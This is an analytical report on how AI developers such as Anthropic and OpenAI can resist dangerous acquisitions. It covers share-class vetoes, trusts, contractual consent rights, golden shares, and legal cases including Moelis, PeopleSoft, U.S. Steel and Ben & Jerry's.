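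AI Lab Watch found figures in the charter. From November 2025, changing the trust's powers would take either 85 per cent of the general vote or the agreement of three groups:

- 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by the founders,
- half of the Series A preferred stock, which went to Anthropic's earliest investors, and
- 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.

The change also needed the agreement of 75 per cent of the directors. On a board of seven this means six, so at least three of the four directors appointed by the trust would have had to support reducing its power. If they seemed likely to, the trustees could replace them first.

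By contrast, loops finds nothing in the September 2026 charter that lets other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Any way for shareholders to dismantle the trust, loops reasons, had to be in the trust agreement, the private contract that set it up. AI Lab Watch had noticed the same puzzle in the earlier charter, where one clause set thresholds for amending the trust's powers and another seemed to forbid disempowering the trust while the Class T share existed.

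Mowshowitz read the October prospectus and reached a third conclusion: the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

These writers may all be right about the documents they read. The 2024 charter counted the votes of preferred stock, which usually converts into common stock when a start-up lists, so those thresholds could hardly have survived unchanged. Mowshowitz's account is the only one of the four based on the plans for the listed company. It also fits the creation of Class E, which lets employees vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". If he is right, Class E is partly a check on the co-founders, who cannot overrule the trust on their own.

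It is a worse check on a rich buyer. Each co-founder had about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and many employees own ordinary shares too. A bid at twice the market price would make both groups much richer. Anthropic gave the trustees their power because they would gain nothing from such a bid, but the people who could overrule them would be among those who gained most. The co-founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth weaken this incentive, though someone who has promised 80 per cent of a fortune to good causes may still want that fortune to be large.

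### Where the preferred stock went

The special shares at OpenAI (Class N) and Anthropic (classes T, F and E) are all common stock, though a company in the 1980s would have used preferred stock for the same purpose. The difference is mostly in the name. Preferred stock traditionally gets its dividends, or its money back in a liquidation, before common stock does, but a class veto does not depend on that priority, and a Delaware charter can give one to either kind of stock.

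A golden share is a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares look like golden shares but work differently. Class F has no special veto and blocks a merger only because it has more votes than all the other shares combined. Class T controls who sits on the board. To give the trust a true veto, Anthropic would have to amend the charter to require a separate Class T vote on any merger and on transfers of the weights. The merger provision would need the broad wording that Veasey recommended after the Avatex case.

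Anthropic could still use ordinary preferred stock in a rights plan. Before the listing, according to loops, the board could issue, by a simple majority vote, stock that the charter had already authorised. Newly listed Delaware companies usually authorise some blank-check preferred stock. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists five classes of common stock and no preferred, so it is unclear whether the full charter authorises any.

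A rights plan would do little for Anthropic at present because no purchase of shares can outvote Class F. It could be useful if a bidder started to build a large stake, hoping the co-founders would disagree, and more useful once Class F had lapsed. By then the trust would have chosen a majority of the board, which would have the power to adopt the plan.

### Founder control elsewhere

Other leading developers mostly rely on a founder whom nobody can outvote. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares, and that Musk has shares with extra votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives ten votes to each share of a class held mainly by its founders, Larry Page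 and Sergey Brin, who together have about half of the votes.

Founders can get such terms more easily than they used to. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. That need not mean founder control is good for investors, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it.

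Founder control is a strong defence against a dangerous buyer only if the founder opposes the sale. Zuckerberg could refuse any offer for Meta, or accept one without the agreement of a trust or foundation. Musk already controlled both xAI and SpaceX when xAI became part of SpaceX. The model weights moved to a much bigger owner without a hostile bid for takeover defences to block.

Private laboratories have a simpler defence because a stranger cannot buy their shares on an exchange. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned down an approach from Meta in 2025. Sutskever kept the company and its research, but Meta then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, which no class of stock could have prevented.

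| Developer | Who can refuse a bidder | Source of the power | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | Co-founders and Long-Term Benefit Trust | 50.1% of the general vote; most board seats | Co-founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Shares with extra votes | He can agree to a sale |
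| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than half of the votes | He can agree to a sale |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Ten votes per share, about half of the total | They can agree to a sale, or lose votes by selling shares |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its leaders and private investors | No publicly traded shares | A rival can hire its staff |

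## Can a contract stop a developer from being acquired?

The defences at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals mostly depend on who holds which shares. A developer could instead promise by contract not to sell itself without another party's consent. Its board can usually agree to this without a shareholder vote, and the other party could be a safety organisation that owns almost no stock.

A merger that ignores a class veto is invalid because it lacks a vote that the charter requires, but a merger that only breaks a contract generally takes effect unless a court stops it in time. If it does take effect, the company owes the other party a remedy, usually money.

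### Ken Moelis's vetoes

In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. It required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing money, issuing shares and dissolving the company, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down most of the agreement. Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board unless the charter provides otherwise, and the court found that Moelis's vetoes restricted the board too much. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) points out that most or all of the vetoes would have been valid in the charter.

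This alarmed many companies. Hiatt (2025) describes such agreements as highly popular, often because they let a shareholder keep control after selling some of its shares or being diluted. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to its corporation law. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), a company can promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only if a named person or body consents. The company must get something in return, and its board sets the minimum. According to the official synopsis, companies can still make the same kinds of promises to non-shareholders, such as customers, under an older provision.

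The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the vetoes had been legal. The pension fund lost because it had waited nearly ten years to sue, as the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains. The court held that the terms were at worst voidable, meaning that they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. If they had been void, they would never have had any effect, and the delay would not have barred the suit. Under the new test, which Laster (2026) describes in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, a term is not void if the company could have achieved the same result by another lawful route, such as its charter.

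A contractual veto over a sale is therefore legally much more secure than it was in early 2024. In the Goosehead case, the founders of the insurance business and some early investors could veto a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets, or the disposal of any asset for a price above 15 per cent of the company's total assets. They kept this power as long as they owned a tenth of the stock. At an AI developer, the 15 per cent rule would cover a sale of the weights at a high price, but it might not cover a cheap licence.

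A shareholder sued, and the settlement added an exception that lets Goosehead's board go ahead without consent if, after giving the founders' group a hearing, it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this. Such an exception could defeat a safety veto at an ordinary corporation, because directors who received a very high cash offer would conclude that their duties required them to sell. Leaving the exception out would not entirely solve the problem. According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis, directors still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to perform or break such a contract, including in a sale of the company, and a court can still set the contract aside. Directors of a public benefit corporation would find it easier to justify keeping the promise.

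The contract also binds only the company, so it does not stop a shareholder, such as a pension fund, from accepting a tender offer. But it still binds the company after a new owner takes over. If the company had promised not to weaken a model's safeguards without consent, the new directors could not redeem that promise as they could a poison pill, although the company could break it and pay damages.

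### PeopleSoft's refunds

Many contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party certain rights if someone new takes over the company. For example, a lender may demand repayment, or a customer may cancel. These clauses mostly protect the party that asked for them, but they can also deter a buyer.

In June 2003 the software company Oracle made a hostile offer of $16 a share for its rival PeopleSoft. Businesses hesitated to buy PeopleSoft's products because Oracle might stop supporting them. PeopleSoft responded with a "customer assurance programme", which promised to pay customers between two and five times their licence fees if someone bought the company and then cut back support.

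IT World Canada's *PeopleSoft reinstates customer assurance program* quotes a spokesman who denied that the programme was a takeover defence and said it would never cost PeopleSoft anything. The second claim was more or less true, because PeopleSoft would have to pay only if it came under new ownership. The potential bill grew with every new contract. It was about $391 million when PeopleSoft reinstated the programme and $1.56 billion in early 2004, when Oracle was offering $9.4 billion (InternetNews' *PeopleSoft CAP Could Cost Oracle $1.56B*). By that October it was $2.4 billion, according to CRN's *Peoplesoft 3Q Finally Sees Rising Profit*.

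PeopleSoft changed the wording of the promise several times. CRN's *PeopleSoft Policy Change Angers Suitor Oracle* reports that the company quietly extended it to cover a takeover within two years instead of one, and product changes within four years instead of two. One version counted a change in the board's majority as a takeover. eWeek's *PeopleSoft Extends Customer Assurance Program* reports that PeopleSoft later narrowed this to a board change that led to an acquisition. PeopleSoft also dropped terms that, in Oracle's view, even a well-intentioned buyer could not have met (Tech Monitor).

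PeopleSoft's shareholders complained that the programme was worse than a poison pill because the board could not cancel rights customers already had. *Oracle chokes on PeopleSoft's poison pill* (The Register, November 2003) reported that Oracle had warned the Delaware court it might have to abandon its bid. The court declined to schedule an early hearing on an injunction against the programme.

Oracle kept bidding. It had raised its offer to $26 a share by February 2004, then cut it to $21 and raised it to $24 in November. PeopleSoft's *Schedule 14D-9* (2004) records that holders of 60.8 per cent of the shares accepted the $24 offer, but the board still rejected it as too low. On 12 December the two companies agreed on $26.50. The agreement came three days before the court was due to hear argument about the programme, so the court never ruled on whether the refunds were legal.

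PeopleSoft also had a rights plan, and Oracle was fighting a government antitrust lawsuit until September 2004, so the refunds cannot be the only reason for the 18-month delay or the higher price. They did not stop the acquisition. They may have been one reason Oracle soon promised to support PeopleSoft's products until 2013, though Oracle also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the customers.

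That suggests an AI developer could make better use of such clauses by tying the payment to the new owner's behaviour. Suppose its business customers pay $50 billion a year, and it promises them two years' fees back if a new owner weakens the model's safeguards. Only a buyer who weakened them would owe the $100 billion. But customers would have to notice the change and want to complain, and some might prefer a model that refuses less. A buyer who expected to earn far more than $100 billion from the model could also treat the refunds as part of the price.

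Clauses in cloud and financing contracts may deter the wrong buyers. A cloud company could reserve the right to stop supplying computing power if the developer changed hands. That would be a serious problem for a buyer without data centres, but would matter little to one that planned to scale the model up on its own machines. Similarly, a lender's right to immediate repayment mainly deters buyers who are short of cash.

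### A pact among developers

Developers could also promise each other not to sell to certain buyers, though no group of them appears to have proposed this publicly. The nearest thing is probably OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This commitment covers only OpenAI's own conduct and gives nobody a right to refuse a sale.

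Suppose the five leading developers agreed that none would sell to a buyer whom the other four considered reckless. They might all be sincere, but they would also benefit from keeping out a strong new competitor or denying a struggling rival a rich owner. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree on whom they will deal with.

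A pact between developers to refuse certain buyers might break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A pact about buyers differs from a ban on price competition, and a judge might look at it more carefully, but the developers would be taking a large risk. Their own shareholders could also sue, since fewer permitted bidders means lower offers. In 2014 a group of private equity firms finished paying about $590 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to compete for each other's takeover targets.

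A developer can avoid most of this by making its promise to a safety body that does not compete with it. Several developers could sign the same standard contract, as long as each decided to do so independently. If each signed only because the safety body had assured it that the others would, a court might treat the separate contracts as one agreement among rivals.

### A sample clause

A contract between a developer and a safety body, here called the guardian, might read:

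> The company will give the guardian 60 days' notice before it merges, or before it sells, licenses or copies a covered model's weights to anyone outside the company. It will not do any of these with a restricted buyer unless the guardian consents in writing. If a restricted buyer gains control of the company in any other way, the company will not retrain a covered model, weaken its safeguards or move its weights until the guardian consents. A restricted buyer is anyone with more than five times the company's computing power, anyone whose safeguards an independent evaluator has not approved, and anyone acting for either. The guardian may ask a court to enforce these promises, and the company accepts that money would not make up for a breach.

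The trigger has to come before the weights move. A large merger usually takes months to complete after signing, which leaves time to go to court. But if the weights took up two terabytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under half an hour. The clause therefore requires notice before a transfer, with a longer notice period than the five days in Anthropic's earlier charter. Notice depends on the company's honesty, so the guardian would also need a way to check, such as access to the logs of the systems that hold the weights.

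The second paragraph deals with tender offers by restricting what the company can do under its new owner. This restriction could do serious commercial harm, since a developer that cannot retrain its models may fall behind within months. The company's shareholders would probably argue that its real purpose was to make a takeover impossible. The contract also needs to define the covered models in a way the company cannot quietly change. If it just refers to the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy, the company can change which models are covered by editing the policy.

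Defining a restricted buyer is harder. A list of names is clear, but a listed buyer can buy through someone else, and the most dangerous bidder may not be on the list. A ban on "reckless" buyers would cover more of them but lead to years of argument about what "reckless" means. Computing power is easier to estimate, but barring buyers with more than five times the developer's own would also exclude some careful technology companies that might rescue a developer in trouble. Approval by an independent evaluator is probably the most useful test, if the evaluator can see the buyer's actual plans, though it would miss a buyer that changed those plans after the purchase.

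Usually only the parties to a contract, or people it is expressly meant to benefit, can enforce it, so a member of the public who feared a bioweapon could not sue under this one. The two parties can also cancel it by agreement, and a guardian that badly needed money might sell its consent. PeopleSoft's refund promises were harder to cancel because so many customers held them, but thousands of customers could not have met to approve a good buyer. Finding a guardian who can approve a sale but isn't easily bought off is also a problem for share vetoes.

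### Why the remedy has to be an injunction

Courts usually deal with a broken contract by awarding damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would be if the other side had kept its word. That works badly here because a safety body loses almost no money when a developer sells to the wrong buyer, so it might win only a dollar. The contract could set a large fixed sum instead, but judges may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, and nobody can reasonably estimate the loss a misused model would cause.

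Even a huge award of damages would leave the buyer with the weights. Ordering the buyer to return them might not be enough either, because the buyer could have kept copies or used the model to train another one. The guardian therefore needs an injunction, a court order that forbids the transfer before it happens.

To get an injunction, the guardian would have to show that it was likely to win and that the harm would be irreparable, meaning that money could not put it right later. The clause's last sentence is there because Delaware judges often accept a contract's own statement that harm would be irreparable, though they do not have to. Section 122(18) makes the company subject to whatever remedies contract law allows. According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis, however, a court cannot order a company to carry out a deal that still lacks a legally required shareholder vote. This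 limit should matter little to a guardian, who wants to prevent a deal rather than force one.

Remedies under section 122(18) apply to the company, not its directors personally, so until a judge issues an order, a board determined to break the promise mostly risks the company's money. Even then, an order from a Delaware court may have little effect on a foreign buyer that already has the model weights.

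### Deleting the weights

A more drastic clause would require the developer to delete its weights on a change of control, so a hostile buyer would acquire the company without its model.

It is hard to see who would delete the weights. If deletion is due when the sale completes, the engineers responsible will already work for the new owner. If it is due earlier, the company may destroy its model over a deal that then falls through. The weights also sit on many machines, including backups and computers rented from cloud providers, and nobody can prove that no copy survives. When the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models in 2021, it relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

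An outside custodian would be more reliable. The company could encrypt the stored weights and give the custodian part of the key, to be withheld until the guardian or a court had approved the buyer. This arrangement has the major advantage of being reversible. But it gives less protection than it seems to, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a company with millions of customers always has decrypted weights on its computers.

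Directors would also struggle to defend a deletion clause in court. If the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation adopted one against a bidder, it would have to show under *Unocal* that destroying the company's main asset was a reasonable response and did not make a takeover impossible. The board would very likely lose. Shareholders could also call the deletion corporate waste, meaning that the company gave up assets for so little in return that no sensible businessperson would agree to it. A public benefit corporation that had the clause from the start and told every investor about it would have a better case, but its directors would still need to explain why they could not lock the weights away instead. Lenders who had relied on the model's value would also object.

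All this might only delay the buyer. If training a replacement model took 10^26 operations, a buyer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish in about 29 days. It would also need the training data, the code and people who knew how to use them, but it would have bought those with the company.

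## Who should have to consent to a sale, and what follows from giving them that power?

A class veto, or a contract like the sample above, lets one party refuse a buyer. An AI developer that wants either could give that power to its investors, its founders, its employees, a trust or foundation, or a government. These candidates differ in what they would get from a sale, who can replace them and whose interests they have to serve.

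A simple model helps to compare them. A holder will consent if

(its share of the premium) + (any side payment) > (the harm it counts)

The premium is the offer minus the company's market value. A side payment is anything the holder gets that other shareholders don't, such as a bonus, a job or a donation to a favourite cause. The harm the holder counts is the part of the damage it cares about, minus any good it thinks the sale would do.

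Suppose a buyer offers a $50 billion premium, and the sale creates a one in ten chance that somebody misuses the model and does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the premium. A holder of 1 per cent of the company gains $0.5 billion by consenting, so it will refuse only if it values avoiding each dollar of expected harm at half a cent or more. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26 per cent of OpenAI, would gain $13 billion, so it would have to value avoiding each dollar of harm at 13 cents or more. A holder with no economic interest gains nothing from the sale, so it will refuse if it sees any net harm.

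A disinterested holder therefore seems the best choice, but it may misjudge the buyer, or a bidder may win over its members with side payments. It also gets nothing from a sale, so it has little reason to risk approving a good one.

| Holder | What a sale brings it | Who can replace it | Whom it has to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | A share of the price, often paid first | Nobody, unless they sell their shares | The people whose money they manage |
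| Founders | A fortune, but often the loss of control | Usually nobody | The company when they act as directors; mostly themselves when they vote their shares |
| Employees | A share of the price, and perhaps bonuses to stay | Managers, by hiring and dismissing people | Nobody, when they vote their shares |
| Trust or foundation | Nothing, or money for its cause | Usually its own members | Its stated purpose |
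| Government | Jobs, investment or political credit | Voters | The public |

### Investors who want their money back

Venture investors already hold vetoes at most private start-ups, but their preferred stock can also make a sale more likely. It usually carries a liquidation preference, which entitles them to a fixed sum, often what they paid, before the common shareholders get anything. Charters normally treat a sale of the company as a liquidation.

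Suppose investors have put $10 billion into a struggling AI developer. They can either claim their $10 billion preference or convert their stock into 40 per cent of the common stock. A buyer offers $10 billion for the whole company. If the board refuses, the company has an even chance of being worth $30 billion or $2 billion a year later.

| | Investors | Common shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
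| Sell now | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Refuse, and do well | $12 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| Refuse, and do badly | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Refuse, on average | $7 billion | $9 billion | $16 billion |

The company is worth $16 billion on average if it stays independent, but the investors gain $3 billion more on average by selling it for $10 billion. They would want to accept the offer even if they knew nothing about the buyer.

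Something similar happened at Trados, a translation software company whose investors had lost patience with its growth. In 2005 the board sold it to another translation company, SDL, for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan the board had adopted to encourage them to find a buyer. The preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million, which was less than their $57.9 million preference, and the common shareholders received nothing.

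A common shareholder sued. In 2013 Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest and that the board had never really considered the common shareholders. The directors still won because Laster concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing. He found that Trados was unlikely to grow faster than the preference, much of which increased by 8 per cent a year. The case gives investors' directors a reason to consider the common shareholders, but it does not protect anyone whom the buyer might harm.

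Investors often also have drag-along rights, which let them require other shareholders to vote for a sale the investors have approved, or to sell on the same terms. A developer that gave a safety body a veto would therefore need to check its older agreements and limit any drag-along rights to sales the safety body had approved.

Liquidation preferences matter much less at a developer worth many times what its investors put in, because those investors do better by converting to common stock. The preferences matter most at a developer in trouble, which also has the fewest buyers to choose from.

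### Founders and employees

At many AI developers, nobody can outvote the founders, who may care about more than the price, but that may not prevent a sale. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield ran the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's partly for progressive causes and controlled it through a second class of stock. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it.

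The law did not clearly force Ben & Jerry's directors to sell. As Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Vermont law did not require directors to put shareholders first, and since 1998 it had expressly let them consider whether the company was better off independent. Even founders with a mission and enough votes to block a sale may give in when the business is doing badly.

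People whose consent is required may also refuse for the wrong reasons. A founder who would lose control in a sale has a personal reason to find every buyer dangerous, and shareholders who suspect this can do little about it.

Employees have some power over a sale even without special shares, because a buyer is paying largely for the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. If a developer's employees threatened to leave if a reckless bidder bought the company, the bidder would probably take the threat seriously.

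However, OpenAI's employees were resisting a board that was supposed to protect the company's mission. They also owned shares, and press reports at the time said they had been about to sell some at a valuation of $86 billion. A *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about profit than a social mission. A bidder can add to the financial incentive by offering bonuses to those who stay.

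If employees have a formal vote, as Anthropic's prospectus provides for on certain limited matters, managers can gradually change who votes because they decide who works at the company. A buyer who already controlled the managers could use that power too.

### The president's share in U.S. Steel

Governments have held vetoes over companies for decades. The British government kept golden shares in many of the businesses it privatised in the 1980s, including the oil company Britoil. When BP made a hostile bid for Britoil in 1987, ministers said they would use the share to keep control of the board. They then accepted assurances from BP and let the takeover go ahead. In 1989 they gave up their golden share in Jaguar more than a year early, so that Ford could buy the carmaker.

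The American government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting somebody buy the company. Japan's Nippon Steel had offered nearly $15 billion for it in late 2023, and completed the purchase in June 2025 after signing a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a single share of a new class, Class G preferred stock. Reports by Fortune (2025) and Newsio, in *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), list things the company cannot do without consent:

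- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad,
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States,
- close plants, with specific protection for the Granite City works in Illinois through 2027,
- cut employees' base salaries through 2030,
- reduce or delay $10.8 billion of promised investment, or
- buy an American business that competes with it or with its suppliers.

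The government may also appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global.

U.S. Steel's charter names Donald Trump personally. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that while he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the golden share belonged to whoever was president, but could not reconcile that with the charter's wording. The head of the steelworkers' union complained of "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". In a letter published in November 2025, Trump wrote that he held the share himself. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers for him (AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025)).

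By September 2025, three months after the sale, Trump had used the government's golden share in U.S. Steel to stop a planned shutdown at Granite City, as Paoli reports in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (2025).

The U.S. Steel share is evidence that one preferred share can control what a new owner does after an acquisition. A similar share in an AI developer could require consent before the company moved its weights abroad or weakened a model's safeguards. It would work much like the restrictions in the sample contract, but its terms would be in the charter.

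The Granite City case also shows that a government may use such a share for purposes other than national security. The government had reviewed the sale on national security grounds, then used its new power to save jobs at a plant in Illinois. The terms allowed this, but a president with a share in an AI developer might similarly use it to steer a sale towards an ally, or to demand favours for approving one. Voters can replace the president, though they are unlikely to choose one for his views on AI mergers. A government can also compel a company without owning a share in it, so a golden share may be more useful for setting conditions on a buyer than for giving the state new power.

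### Companies that a trust or foundation controls

A mission guardian is a trust, foundation or group of directors that can put a company's purpose ahead of its investors' wishes. Many successful companies have something like one, but Fried and Reiter argue that most are poor guides to what would happen at an AI developer. Bodies with a mission control Bosch and Patagonia, but neither company has outside investors whose wishes could conflict with that mission. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk do have outside investors. However, the trust behind Hershey pays for a school out of the company's profits, and the foundation behind Novo Nordisk pays for medical research in the same way, so both want roughly what the other shareholders want.

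In a lighter arrangement, common among what supporters call steward-owned companies, a foundation holds about 1 per cent of the votes and a veto over any sale, but has no part in running the business. The German search engine Ecosia adopted a version of this in 2018. It is close to what an AI developer would need, because the foundation decides only whether a sale can go ahead. But unlike an AI developer, Ecosia did not have to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors who might later want to sell.

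The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's charter lets the foundation veto certain major transactions, such as a merger or a sale of material assets, in addition to choosing the directors. It could therefore block such a transaction without replacing the board. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, it would receive a large share of the price if it approved a sale.

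### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to keep an eleven-member board at the new subsidiary. Nine of the directors would choose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, but the independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought would damage it.

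For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then in July 2021, under their chair Anuradha Mittal, they decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. The company announced that it would let the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not let Zinger sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the occupied territory, so the decision threatened the whole Israeli business.

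Unilever had objected, but it suffered most of the consequences. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever shares under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger sued. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period, but it had published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the dispute.

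In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee who was about to lose his contract. It permanently transferred to him everything he needed to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the occupied territories, which made him the owner of the business there. The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed.

Unilever settled that case too. It agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian organisations, which Mittal would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The two sides were back in court by 2024, partly over which organisations should get the money.

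In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category. During the crisis that year, one director said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Altman kept his job, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left.

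Two failures are not much evidence, and the OpenAI case is the weaker one. The independent review found a breakdown of trust rather than a dispute about safety, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors' real motives are uncertain. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports giving guardians a stronger veto. The directors could object to a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from handing over the Israeli business, and they went to court only after the transfer. If Unilever had needed their written consent first, they might have achieved their aim. They also could not stop Unilever from moving Ben & Jerry's to a new parent, which then removed the directors. A guardian at an AI developer would need rights that also covered a sale of the developer's parent company.

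The directors' duties were also much broader than a veto over buyers. They had to decide which causes an ice cream company should support, with no obvious limit on what they might take up. Someone who could only approve or refuse a change of control would have far fewer chances to clash with the owners. But each decision would matter more, since a refusal could ruin a developer that was short of money.

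### Should investors be able to remove the guardian?

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's trust carries less risk because a large majority of shareholders can end it, a power they call a "kill switch". Trustees who know that shareholders can remove them have a reason to avoid extreme decisions, and shareholders would probably hesitate to remove them if humanity were really in danger. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they expect any other company that installs guardians to copy the kill switch.

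Their argument is mainly about the risk to investors. They acknowledge that a kill switch makes it harder for guardians to protect the public, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians, who are harder to remove, are good or bad for society. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for new classes of voting shares.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same feature as the reason not to rely on the trust. If shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, the trustees may be able to act only when investors do not mind much. The article also points out that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit, cannot.

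The critics have the better argument when the trustees are considering a takeover. In an ordinary disagreement, shareholders who remove the trustees still own the company, and will lose money if its model does something terrible. But if a bidder offers cash for every share, the shareholders will have sold before that happens. They therefore have the strongest reason to remove the trustees when the trustees want to refuse a buyer. In the $50 billion example, owners of 85 per cent of the shares would collect $42.5 billion by removing them.

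A developer could keep most of the benefit by suspending the shareholders' power during a bid. Its charter might void any vote to remove the guardian that takes place while an offer is open or in the following year, or that needs the bidder's own shares to pass. Shareholders could still remove a guardian who had become unreasonable about ordinary business, but only when nobody was offering them a premium.

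### What a veto costs

A holder whose consent is essential can demand payment for it, which economists call hold-up. If a sale would create a $50 billion premium but needs one party's signature, that party could hold out for nearly all of the premium, even if it thought the buyer perfectly safe. A guardian that owns no shares may instead demand money for a cause, and Fried and Reiter consider Unilever's payments to organisations chosen by Mittal an example. A developer could forbid its guardian to accept anything connected with a sale, including donations, and bar the guardian's trustees from working for the buyer for several years afterwards.

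Adding veto holders makes a bad sale less likely but a good one harder to complete. Suppose each holder would approve 90 per cent of good buyers and 30 per cent of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. With three holders, fewer than 3 per cent of bad buyers would get through, but the share of good buyers who succeed would fall from 90 per cent to 73. In reality the holders would read the same reports and talk to each other, so a second or third would add less protection than this. They could also fail to agree while the company ran out of money.

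Investors will pay less for shares if someone can prevent a profitable sale. Suppose they think there is a one in five chance that a buyer will eventually offer 50 per cent above the market price, and expect the guardian to refuse half of such offers. The veto then takes about 5 per cent off the value of the shares. If a developer would otherwise be worth $400 billion and wanted to raise $30 billion, it would have to sell investors 7.3 per cent of itself instead of 7.0 per cent.

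That is a fairly small drawback for investors, who have accepted worse. OpenAI used to warn its backers to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and they still gave it billions. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, even though its trust was already entitled to choose most of the board. But investors with leverage do push back. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on profits. A weaker developer might have to give up its guardian to get funding.

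A veto also protects the people already in charge. Managers who don't fear a takeover can do a poor job for a long time, and a guardian that chooses its own successors may become just as hard to remove. If the managers know the guardian will refuse every buyer, they have no reason to look for a careful one, even when that buyer would protect the models better than they do.

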